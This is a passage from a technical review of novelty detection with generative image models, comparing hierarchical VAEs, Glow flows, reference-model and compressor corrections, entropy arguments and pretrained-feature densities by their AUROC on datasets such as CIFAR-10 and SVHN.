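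In the five-layer model, the four fixed levels scored between 92.7 and 95.8 on SVHN, so even the worst was close to the adaptive ratio's 94.2. This is surprising because $LLR^{>1}$ did badly in the three-layer model, and the lowest layer has the same listed size, 128, in both models.

Havtorn's group measured 26.8 and 8.3 for the ELBO of their hierarchical VAE on these pairs, a strong reversal. With the new loss, the ELBO performs at about chance. The networks differ in other ways, but the change suggests that the new loss alters how the model ranks images even when the encoder supplies the latents at every layer. The loss may therefore do more than make the upper layer carry information.

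Li and colleagues applied the same score, $LLR^{>2}$, to four kinds of three-layer model to separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the model with the informative loss scored 93.0, while the three trained in the ordinary way (a bottom-up hierarchical VAE, a top-down one and BIVA) scored between 75.2 and 86.3. This result is the best evidence that the loss helps, because the bottom-up VAE has the same network structure as the model with the informative loss. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the three ordinarily trained models scored between 92.5 and 97.6, and the model with the informative loss scored within that range, at 97.4.

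Comparisons on other grey-scale datasets look favourable to the informative model but depend on the baseline. With the adaptive ratio and cursive Japanese characters as the novel images, the informative model scored 95.0 and Li's version of the ordinary bottom-up model scored 86.4. Havtorn and colleagues had already reached 97.4 on the same pair of datasets with ordinary training and the plain layer ratio. On colour photographs of faces and places, the informative model beat BIVA by only a few points.

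The reconstructions support the claim about collapse more clearly, at least for deep models. In the ordinary five-layer model, reconstructions from the top one or two layers looked like much the same T-shirts whether the input was clothing or a digit. In the informative model, reconstructions from the same layers remained realistic, and those of digits kept structure from clothing. Collapse is a less convincing explanation for shallow models. The ordinary three-layer model trained by Havtorn's group reached 98.4 on the grey-scale pair, which it could hardly have done if its upper layers had been useless.

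### Dividing a fixed latent budget

Williamson's group start from the observation that designers usually choose layer sizes by habit. They fix the total number of latent dimensions $b$ and the number of layers $N$, and make each layer smaller than the one below by the same factor $r$. The sizes then form a geometric series, and requiring them to add up to $b$ gives the size of layer $i$:

$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{\,i-1}}{1-r^N}.$$

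A small $r$ puts nearly all the dimensions in the lowest layer, and an $r$ close to 1 makes the layers nearly equal. For CIFAR-10, the paper states a budget of 228 dimensions over three layers, but the sizes it lists for $r = 0.25$ are 170, 43 and 11, which add up to 224. The sizes for the other ratios also add up to 224. With a budget of 228, the formula would give 174, 43 and 11. The true budget was therefore probably 224, which is also the total for the usual design of 128, 64 and 32.

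Williamson and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four ratios and for several designs that do not shrink steadily. They scored every model with the layer ratio, using 1,000 importance samples. The table shows the AUROC for most of the CIFAR-10 designs.

| Sizes of $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ | $r$ | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 202, 20, 2 | 0.1 | 31.0 |
| 170, 43, 11 | 0.25 | 88.0 |
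| 128, 64, 32 | 0.5 | 87.3 |
| 97, 73, 54 | 0.75 | 84.6 |
| 91, 42, 91 | none | 87.1 |
| 70, 77, 77 | about 1 | 68.2 |
| 56, 80, 98 | none | 26.3 |

Poorly chosen layer sizes can make the detector fail. With a two-dimensional top layer, the model scored 31.0, and reconstructions from that layer showed almost nothing of the image. But the best ratio improved on the usual design by only 0.7 points, far less than the variation between training runs. A design that shrinks and then expands (91, 42, 91) did almost as well as either, so the layers don't have to shrink steadily.

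The best ratio was 0.75 when training on Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. With Fashion-MNIST as the training set and MNIST as the novel images, the best layer sizes (14, 10 and 8) scored 94.8, while the sizes used by Havtorn's group (8, 16 and 8) scored 91.7. Both scores are below the 98.4 that Havtorn's group reported, though Williamson's group used a different pixel distribution in the decoder. With MNIST as the training set and Fashion-MNIST as the novel images, the best ratio scored 99.9, while designs whose layers did not shrink steadily scored between 83.7 and 92.1.

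The budget may not hold the total latent capacity constant. In the colour model of Havtorn's group, the sizes 128 and 64 are numbers of channels on a 16 × 16 and an 8 × 8 grid, while the 32 in the top layer are single coordinates. Williamson and colleagues say that they parameterised the latent variables in the same way. If they also kept the grids, moving from 128, 64, 32 to 170, 43, 11 raises the total number of coordinates from 36,896 to 46,283, so the comparison would change the total capacity as well as how the layers share it.

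### More information in the top layer did not always mean better detection

Williamson's group also estimated the mutual information between the image and the top layer for each ratio. The estimate was lowest at $r = 0.1$, where detection was generally worst, and rose as the top layer grew, but detection did not always improve with it. On CIFAR-10, the estimate increased sharply with $r$, yet detection was best at $r = 0.25$. Detection was best at $r = 0.5$ on MNIST and at $r = 0.75$, the largest ratio tested, on Fashion-MNIST.

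The estimates are rough because the method replaces $\log p(x)$ with the ELBO, which makes them too high, and samples the other layers from their priors, which tends to make them too low. These errors may differ between ratios. Still, the finding agrees with how the ratio works. A detector needs upper layers that predict the details of familiar images well and those of novel images badly. If the top layer has enough capacity to describe almost any image, it can describe the novel ones too, which lowers their scores.

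This qualifies the case for the informative loss. Li and colleagues showed that empty upper layers are bad for detection, and the result at $r = 0.1$ is consistent with this. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the useful amount of information was intermediate, so putting as much as possible into the upper layers is not necessarily best. Mutual information alone does not identify the useful amount, because it measures how much information about an image the layer holds, regardless of which information it is.

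### What the theorem on latent budgets proves

Williamson and colleagues prove that a best ratio $r^*$ exists. They suppose that each layer contributes some amount $f(l_i)$ to detection, depending only on its size, and define the total as

$$\mathcal{F}(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(l_i).$$

They assume that $f$ is continuous and bounded, that it stops rising for large layers, and that it approaches a fixed minimum as a layer's size approaches zero. A continuous function on a closed and bounded interval reaches its maximum, so they conclude that some $r^*$ between 0 and 1 is best.

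The range they use, $0 < r \le 1$, is not closed, because it leaves out 0. Adding 0 repairs the proof, but the best value could then be $r = 0$, where the lowest layer gets the whole budget and no hierarchy remains. The theorem is hardly necessary in practice, because layer sizes are whole numbers, so a fixed budget allows only finitely many designs, one of which must be at least as good as the rest. The theorem also doesn't locate the best ratio, so the group had to search for it by training models.

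The theorem's assumptions also conflict with the experiments. If every layer contributes according to the same function, reversing the order of the sizes leaves the total unchanged. But the sizes 97, 73, 54 scored 84.6 against SVHN, while 56, 80, 98, nearly the reverse, scored 26.3. If each extra dimension in a layer always helps less than the one before, the total is highest when all layers are the same size. But the nearly equal sizes 70, 77, 77 scored 68.2, below the 84.6 of the first design. A layer's position evidently matters as well as its size, and the theorem doesn't account for position.

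### A more flexible prior

The ratio depends on how well the model can predict the lower variables from the upper ones, so one can also improve the prediction and leave the upper variables as they are. Cui, Wu and Han (2023), in *Learning Joint Latent Space EBM Prior Model for Multi-layer Generator*, did this with BIVA. In an ordinary hierarchical VAE, the prior treats the coordinates within a layer as independent once the layer above is known. Cui's group multiply that prior by a learned correction:

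$$p_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} f_i(z_i)\right]\,p(z_{L})\prod_{i=1}^{L-1}p(z_i|z_{i+1}).$$

Each $f_i$ is a small neural network that gives high values to plausible combinations of coordinates within layer $i$, and $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. The correction makes the prior an *energy-based model*. Sampling from it takes many small, noisy steps along the gradient of the log-density.

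For detection, Cui and colleagues infer the upper layers from the image, sample the lower ones from the corrected prior, and use a difference similar to the layer ratio as the score. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN they report 92.7, compared with 88.5 for BIVA alone. This is close to the 93.0 and 94.2 from the informative loss, a quite different method. For deep models such as BIVA, they first train the VAE as usual, then fit the correction to latent variables from its encoder. The upper layers therefore hold the same information as before, so the extra 4.2 points must come from the new prior and the adapted score.

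## The case for correcting the likelihood or changing the input instead

The methods described above detect novelty using the upper levels of a single density model. Other researchers prefer to correct the likelihood of the whole image, or to model the output of a network that already recognises objects instead of pixels. Neither approach requires the upper levels of a density model to have learned what an image depicts.

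### Subtracting a model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues, who proposed the final-scale score, developed a second remedy in the same paper. They train one Glow on the familiar images and another on Tiny Images, and score each image by the *reference-model ratio*,

$$R(x) = \log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where a low value suggests novelty. If both models reward smooth surfaces and ordinary edges equally, this shared part of the log-likelihood cancels. What remains reflects how the training images differ from images in general.

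CIFAR-10 images take 3.36 bits per dimension under the Glow trained on them and 3.41 under the Glow trained on Tiny Images, so the remainder is only about 150 bits per image, out of more than 10,000. The table shows how well this remainder detects novelty, and it includes a variant that uses the PNG file format as the reference.

| Trained on | Novel images | Likelihood alone | PNG reference | Tiny Images reference |
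|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8 | 75.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 69.3 | 83.6 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 10.3 | 68.4 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 66.3 | 77.5 | 81.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 74.4 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 99.6 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

When CIFAR-10 is the training set, the reference-model ratio beats the final-scale score by one point on house numbers and by six points on rooms and outdoor scenes. It does not worsen detection in the last two rows, where plain likelihood already works.

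The model of the familiar images and the reference model need to be of the same kind. When Schirrmeister's group kept Glow for the familiar images but used PixelCNN++ as the reference, the AUROC fell to 16.6 against SVHN and 16.8 against LSUN. PixelCNN++ is a much better density model than Glow on CIFAR images, but its advantage on SVHN is smaller, so subtracting its log-likelihood lowers the scores of the familiar images most. When PixelCNN++ was used for both models, the AUROC was 94.4 against SVHN and 92.9 against LSUN.

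The group also computed the ratio scale by scale, which tests whether the two remedies can be combined. At the last scale, subtracting the reference lowered the AUROC from 92.9 to 83.6 against SVHN and from 82.8 to 75.1 against LSUN. They had not expected the ratio to do best at this scale, which holds little of the shared texture. Le Lan and Dinh's objection about coordinates still applies, because two separately trained networks feed different features into their last scales.

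The first scale's results are harder to reconcile with the view that lower levels should be discarded. Subtracting the reference raised the score of its contribution against SVHN from 7.0 to 84.6, so the scale apparently carries information specific to the training set that the shared statistics hide. The benefit is not general, because the same subtraction lowered its score against LSUN from 70.3 to 63.6.

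### Training against outside images

With a broad collection at hand, one can also use it during training. Schirrmeister and colleagues add an *outlier loss* to the usual training objective, which for each outside image $x_g$ is

$$L_o = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_g) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This is the loss of a classifier that uses only the ratio to recognise $x_g$ as an outside image. Minimising it lowers $\log p_{\text{in}}(x_g)$, but this effect weakens once the reference model gives the image a clearly higher likelihood. Log-likelihoods of images can be thousands of nats, so the group divide them by a temperature $T = 1000$ to keep the sigmoid from saturating. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 6000 after a brief manual search on CIFAR-10.

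| Score, trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN, without the loss | SVHN, with it | LSUN, without the loss | LSUN, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 8.8 | 95.5 | 69.3 | 94.9 |
| Final-scale score | 92.9 | 96.4 | 82.8 | 95.1 |
| Reference-model ratio | 93.9 | 98.6 | 89.2 | 94.1 |

The loss shrinks the final scale's lead over the full likelihood on SVHN from 84 points to 0.9. The choice of level hardly matters on these pairs for anyone who can train against a broad set of outside images.

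In that case, it is less clear that a density model is needed. As a further baseline, Schirrmeister's group trained an ordinary classifier to tell CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, without labels for what the images show. It scored 93 against both SVHN and LSUN, close to the ratio's score without the outlier loss. Much of both methods' success may therefore come from the outside images.

The drawback of this approach is that it needs these images. One Glow trained on Tiny Images can serve as the reference for any narrower set of photographs, but the reference must cover the kind of image one hopes to detect. On the BRATS brain scans, replacing the Tiny Images reference with one trained on all four scan modalities, including the three that the test treated as novel, raised the ratio's AUROC from 68.3 to 78.3. The final-scale score did worse than the ratio with either reference on these scans, but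 it needs no reference images.

### A file compressor as the second model

A file compressor supplies a reference without any training. In Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, the novelty score is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per dimension. A code that spends $n$ bits on an image corresponds to a model that gives the image probability $2^{-n}$. The score is thus a reference-model ratio with the sign reversed, in which the compressor plays the part of a universal model of images.

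Serrà and colleagues had good evidence that compressibility matters. They averaged the pixels in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between compressed size and the log-likelihood of models trained on CIFAR-10 ranged from −0.90 to −0.96. PNG size alone ranked house numbers against CIFAR-10 almost exactly as Glow did, with an AUROC of 7.7 compared with Glow's 8.3.

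The paper's best-known result is an AUROC of 95.0 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using Glow and the FLIF compressor. With PNG the AUROC is 78.7, close to the 75.4 that Schirrmeister and colleagues found when they reimplemented the method. The paper calls its score parameter-free, but the choice of compressor acts as a parameter. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC was 49.3 with JPEG2000, 84.1 with PNG and 99.7 with FLIF.

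Two other details make the paper's figures hard to use. Serrà's group compared novel images with the model's own training images instead of unseen ones, and their Glow score separated CIFAR-10's training images from its test images with an AUROC of 61.8, where 50 would be ideal. They also report that a larger Glow raised the PNG result on SVHN from 78.3 to 95.0. But 95.0 is also their FLIF result, and they give 78.7 for PNG in another table, so the increase may come from the compressor instead of the model's size.

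A worse problem is that the correction can damage a detector that works. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that PNG lowered the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 98.3 to 74.4, and against CIFAR-100 from 97.9 to 79.5. They attribute this to PNG and a convolutional network exploiting regularities in images differently, so that subtracting one score from the other leaves a difference unrelated to novelty. *The Signal in the Noise* retested the correction with a more recent flow trained on CelebA faces. The AUROC fell from 72.8 to 22.4 against CIFAR-10, and from 17.9 to 7.7 against SVHN. Yet Kim and Yoon, using a residual flow on the same pair of CelebA and SVHN, measured a rise from 1.6 to 80.0. The benefit evidently depends on which density model the compressor corrects.

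The idea has also spread to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023), Goodier and Campbell found that an image's complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound that come from low noise levels. The model handles fine detail at these levels, so they play much the same role as the lower levels of a VAE or flow. Goodier and Campbell proposed a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio.

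### Why simple images can win even under a good model

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why such corrections help, using the identity given earlier for the last scale's features. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training images, $Q$ that of the novel ones and $p_\theta$ the model. Multiplying and dividing by the density of $P$ inside the logarithm gives

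$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta}{P}\right] + \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) - H(P).$$

The same step works for $Q$, and subtracting the two results yields

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = H(Q) - H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Detection by likelihood works only if the left side is positive. Training shrinks the last term but does not change the entropies, so a low enough $H(Q)$ makes the left side negative.

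Even a model that fits the training distribution perfectly can assign much higher likelihoods to novel data than to training data. Suppose the training distribution $P$ consists of 768 independent standard Gaussian variables, as many as the features that reach Glow's last scale, and the novel distribution $Q$ is the same but with half the standard deviation. Per variable, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.318 nats, and the entropy of $Q$ is lower than that of $P$ by $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. The average log-likelihood is therefore higher for the novel data by 0.375 nats per variable, or 288 nats in total.

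Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to go from averages to individual cases. If the novel data's log-likelihood is higher by $\mu$ on average, and the variances of the two log-likelihoods sum to $v$, then a random novel input has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least $1 - v/\mu^2$. In the example $v$ is 408, so likelihood ranks at most half a per cent of the pairs correctly.

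The identity holds for every model, though, including models that detect house numbers. The outlier loss raised the AUROC of the full likelihood on CIFAR-10 and SVHN from 8.8 to 95.5 without changing either dataset, so the entropies stayed the same and the improvement came from the divergences. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if no image could belong to both datasets, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ would be infinite and a perfect model would give the novel images a likelihood of zero. Real models don't do this, so poor fit must be part of the explanation.

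Applied to the reference-model ratio, the identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_{\text{in}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_{\text{in}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The ratio no longer contains either entropy, but it can still fail if the reference fits the novel images much worse than the familiar ones, as happened with the PixelCNN++ reference. A PNG reference probably fails the same way when the training images are simple house numbers and the novel ones are detailed photographs.

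Among upper-level scores, the entropy account favours the layer likelihood ratio, in which $\log p(x)$ cancels for every image, over the final-scale score, which has its own entropy gap. It also offers a possible reason to use the final scale, since Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest looking for representations with lower entropy and the final scale might provide one. But discarding variables can never increase a divergence, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is no larger for the upper features than for the whole image. Moving to the final scale therefore removes evidence of novelty along with some of the entropy gap, and it helps only if the gap shrinks more than the divergence. The score of 92.9 suggests that this happens for SVHN, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's paper has no experiments, and entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

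### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon take the entropy account literally and raise the entropy of the novel images. If one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to images from $Q$ and calls the result $Q'$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \;\ge\; \frac{D}{2}\log\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/D} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

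The bound follows from the identity by dropping one nonnegative divergence and applying a standard inequality for the entropy of a sum. The bound rises with $\sigma$. In a first experiment, the two researchers added noise only to SVHN images, and the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 100 once $\sigma$ exceeded about 0.01.

In practice, test images are not labeled as novel or familiar, so Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, estimates how novel each one is. A ResNet-152 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs turns the test image into a feature vector. SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity $s$ between this vector and those of the training images, adds noise of standard deviation $0.4(1-s)$ to the test image, and scores the result by the flow's likelihood. The table shows five of the ten pairs that they tested with a residual flow.

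| Trained on | Novel images | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise without the image | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 88.0 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

SPEM corrects the likelihood on every failing pair, but the last two columns show that its success comes from the ResNet similarity. Without a flow, that similarity does at least as well as SPEM on nine of the ten pairs and trails by 0.03 points on the other. Detection also still works when the flow receives only the noise and not the image. Flows give stronger noise a lower likelihood, so in that variant the flow does little more than convert the similarity to another scale.

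Kim and Yoon say they do not claim to beat similarity alone. They argue that the flow helps when the similarity is less reliable, and they test this by drawing similarities at random so that these alone would score about 76. With these similarities, SPEM scored 81.6 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. However, the plain likelihood of the same kind of flow scores 99.7 on that pair, so adding noise guided by an unreliable similarity made a good detector much worse. SPEM therefore strongly supports the claim that added noise lowers likelihoods, but it is weak evidence that correcting entropy detects novelty without help from a pretrained network.

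### Testing whether the latent code looks like noise

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk) tests an image's latent vector instead of using the likelihood as a score. A flow should turn familiar images into standard Gaussian noise, whose coordinates are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The latent vector of a single image therefore supplies thousands of draws to test.

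They apply two tests. The first uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to compare the latent vector's sorted coordinates with the values expected from a standard Gaussian. The second measures the strength of each frequency in the vector (its power spectrum) and divides the standard deviation of those strengths by their mean. This ratio is close to 1 for pure noise and higher when patterns remain. They rank each statistic against its values on familiar images held back from training, and use the larger rank as the novelty score. The held-back images also let a user set the false alarm rate in advance.

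Bomatter's group compared the test with likelihood and with WAIC, the score based on five separately trained models. All three methods used flows defined by differential equations.

| Trained on | Novel images | Likelihood | WAIC | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5 | 33.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6 | 45.0 | 67.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 73.6 | 99.6 |
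| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 60.9 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9 | 44.9 | 98.6 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the noise test beats both the final-scale score (92.9) and the layer likelihood ratio with BIVA (89.1), though it uses a newer model. It doesn't need outside images or a division into levels, so it suits recent flows that have no equivalent of a final scale. WAIC reached only 33.2 on this pair, although earlier work had reported 100 per cent.

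The test also responds to changes in fine detail, which upper-level scores are designed to ignore. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and compression artefacts, the test averaged 85, compared with 59 for the likelihood.

The test does poorly on plain backgrounds. The flow fails to turn large patches of one colour into noise, even in ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so some familiar images look highly novel. The test also has a theoretical gap. A perfect flow turns the whole distribution of familiar images into Gaussian noise, but it may still turn an unfamiliar image into something that looks like noise. Le Lan and Dinh's construction, which swaps the densities of two points without changing the overall distribution, suggests that a different flow with the same likelihoods could hide the patterns the test detects. The test works because actual networks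 leave visible traces of an unfamiliar image in its latent code.

### Modelling the features of a pretrained network

The most direct way to make a density depend on an image's content is to train the density model on features that represent that content. Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to compute 1,792 numbers for each image, then trained a RealNVP on these numbers instead of pixels.

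| Trained on | Novel images | Pixels | EfficientNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |

The feature vectors are more than half as long as the list of pixel values, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. On the standard pair, however, 73.3 is well below the final-scale score of 92.9, so features that are good for classifying ImageNet do not necessarily give house numbers a low density.

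Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, later scaled the idea up by fitting a diffusion model to features of ImageNet photographs and computing its likelihood with a continuous form of the change-of-variables formula. They first confirmed that a stronger density model does not solve the problem on pixels, where a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. With features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images received the higher likelihood.

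Their main test used four sets of novel images, three of them far from ImageNet. With features from a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the average AUROC was 95.2. The best competitor that used the same features without further label information scored 92.9. Giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class raised its average to 96.4, just above the strongest label-based method at 96.2. Once the features have been computed, training the model takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

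The results depend more on the encoder than on the density. With features from three convolutional networks, detection by likelihood averaged between 82 and 83, worse than a simple score based on distance to the nearest training images. However, Ding and colleagues found that models with a better likelihood on familiar features also detected novelty better, whereas models that fit pixels better can be worse at detection.

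A result in Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, helps to explain why the encoder matters so much. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio of the novel density to the familiar one. If novel inputs are spread evenly over the space, the novel density is constant, and ranking by low familiar density is optimal. But whether they are spread evenly depends on the coordinates, since stretching some regions more than others makes an even spread uneven. The encoder sets the coordinates, so choosing one amounts to assuming how novel inputs are distributed.

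The final-scale score rests on the same kind of assumption, but the lower scales of a Glow can stretch the feature space during density training. The density model can't do this with a pretrained encoder, because the encoder is frozen before that training begins.

### The reply about outside data and labels

Defenders of the hierarchy can answer that these encoders bring in knowledge that an unsupervised detector is supposed to do without. For this reason, Havtorn and colleagues limited their main comparison to methods that assume nothing about the novel images. EfficientNet was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, which include many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled collection than the one they treated as familiar. Their best label-free encoder, DINOv2, was trained on the LVD-142M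 collection. Kim and Yoon concede the same about SPEM, and name the plain likelihood of the same flow as the fair baseline for their entropy argument.

This knowledge can matter a lot in medical imaging. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of healthy tissue as familiar and those of tumours as novel. The likelihood scored 89.4 with an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 61.3 with DINO, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan may have no suitable encoder, but it can still train a density model on its own images.

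Two facts weaken this reply. The best-documented final-scale results also started from outside data, because Schirrmeister and colleagues fine-tuned their Glows from one trained on Tiny Images. Some encoders do well without outside data. DINO was trained only on unlabelled photographs from ImageNet-1K, the familiar set in the main test of Ding and colleagues, and the likelihood of its features still averaged 87.2.

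That test also included MAE, an encoder with the same architecture, trained on the same unlabelled photographs. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, which is closer to what a VAE or a flow learns to do than DINO's training is. The likelihood of its features averaged only 63.8, and 41.4 against the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist, which is worse than guessing. MAE is only one encoder, but its failure is a reason to doubt that a network trained to account for pixels will represent objects in its upper levels unless its design makes it do so.

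## What the upper levels encode

Both upper-level scores rely on the assumption that the levels furthest from the pixels represent the objects in a picture. Those levels might instead represent coarser appearance, such as layout, colour and smoothness. House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in all of these ways, so a high AUROC against SVHN is consistent with either possibility. Experiments on the levels themselves give more direct evidence, but a level can hold enough information to recognise an object even if the novelty score does not depend on what the object is.

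### Swapping the last scale between two images

Because a flow is invertible, one can edit an image's latent variables and run the network backwards to see the result. Schirrmeister and colleagues passed a CIFAR-10 image and a house number through a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and swapped their last-scale variables, $z_3$. The hybrid with $z_3$ from the CIFAR-10 image showed the CIFAR-10 object, even though $z_1$ and $z_2$ came from the house number. The other hybrid showed the house number. The group concluded that $z_3$ completely determines the image's class.

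In a second experiment, they held $z_3$ fixed and adjusted $z_1$ and $z_2$ to make the image as likely as possible. This blurred the fine structure and left only the global shape visible.

The final-scale score $c_3$ depends only on $h_2$, which $z_3$ determines. These edits keep $z_3$ fixed, so they don't change $c_3$, apart from small errors when the edited image is rounded to whole pixel values. By this score, the original photograph, its blurred version and the hybrid with a house number's fine detail are therefore equally familiar.

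The swap shows that $z_3$ holds enough information to recognise the object, but not that it encodes anything more abstract than layout and colour. $z_3$ has 768 numbers, as many as a 16 × 16 colour thumbnail, in which a person can recognise many objects. Swapping the thumbnails of two images while leaving their fine detail in place would also move the recognisable object, even though a thumbnail is only a smaller set of pixels. The published example is also a single pair of images from very different datasets. A swap between a cat and a dog in the same pose would be more informative.

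### Comparing levels across models

If the upper levels learn what is specific to the training data, models trained on different datasets should agree at the lower levels and disagree at the upper ones. Glow's correlations of 0.99 for full likelihoods and 0.26 for $c_3$ fit this pattern. Havtorn and colleagues found a similar pattern in hierarchical VAEs. They trained one on Fashion-MNIST and one on MNIST, gave both the same images, and correlated the features their encoders computed at each layer. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones.

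A level can differ between datasets without encoding object class. Images of clothing and digits also differ in their typical outlines and in how much of the picture is black, so a level that encoded only these properties would differ too.

Two networks can learn the same features but spread them differently over their units. This lowers the correlation between units, so some of the disagreement may not come from the data. A natural control is to compare two models trained on the same dataset from different random starting weights. If the correlation between their upper layers dropped as much, the drop would be weak evidence about the datasets. The comparison of $c_3$ avoids this problem because it uses one number per image, but it is still affected by the arbitrary scaling of features described earlier.

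Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, show that different generative models can encode some of the same information in different latent coordinates. They trained five kinds of model on CelebA faces and fitted linear maps between their latent spaces, so that one model's decoder could use the output of another's encoder. When given mapped latent variables from a flow, the other models' decoders produced faces that kept many of the original's visible characteristics.

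They also trained *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers that predict an attribute from a model's frozen latent variables. Probes on the flow were about 80 per cent accurate at predicting whether the face was male and whether it wore heavy makeup. When they trained a Glow for 26 epochs, probe accuracy on most attributes levelled off by the sixth.

A flow's latent variables therefore contain accessible information about faces, but these probes used all 12,288 variables, so the result doesn't show whether that information is in the last scale. Training the same probes on each scale separately would test this better. A flow also discards no information, so measuring how much the flow itself contributes would require a comparison with a probe on the raw pixels.

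### Reconstructions from BIVA's upper layers

Maaløe and colleagues trained a 20-layer BIVA, a hierarchical VAE, on CelebA faces. They took the upper layers' latents from the encoder and sampled the rest from the prior. The fewer layers the encoder supplied, the more the generated face differed from the original. According to the layer sizes in the paper, the top layer is a 4 × 4 grid with one channel, so when the encoder supplies only that layer, it describes the whole face with 16 numbers.

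Havtorn's group looked at which features disappear in such reconstructions. Sunglasses first became ordinary glasses, which are more common in the training data, and then vanished. A man with long hair became a long-haired woman. The group interprets these changes as each replaced layer pushing the image towards a nearby common type.

The reconstructions remain plausible faces, so the model has learned how the parts of a face fit together. This knowledge could lie entirely in the lower part of the network, which turns the top variables into an image, and the top variables may encode much less information.

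The second example even favours the coarse-appearance account. The long hair, which covers a large area, survives, while the smaller features that make the face look like a man's do not. If the top layers mainly represented what the picture shows, we might expect the reverse. But this is only one picture, and the sunglasses are harder to interpret because they are both a meaningful object and a dark patch.

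The drift towards common images could also cause false alarms for people with unusual features. A face with sunglasses belongs to the CelebA distribution, but if the model reconstructs it without the sunglasses, the decoder gives the dark pixels around the eyes a low probability, which raises the layer likelihood ratio.

### Edges in a flow's latent variables

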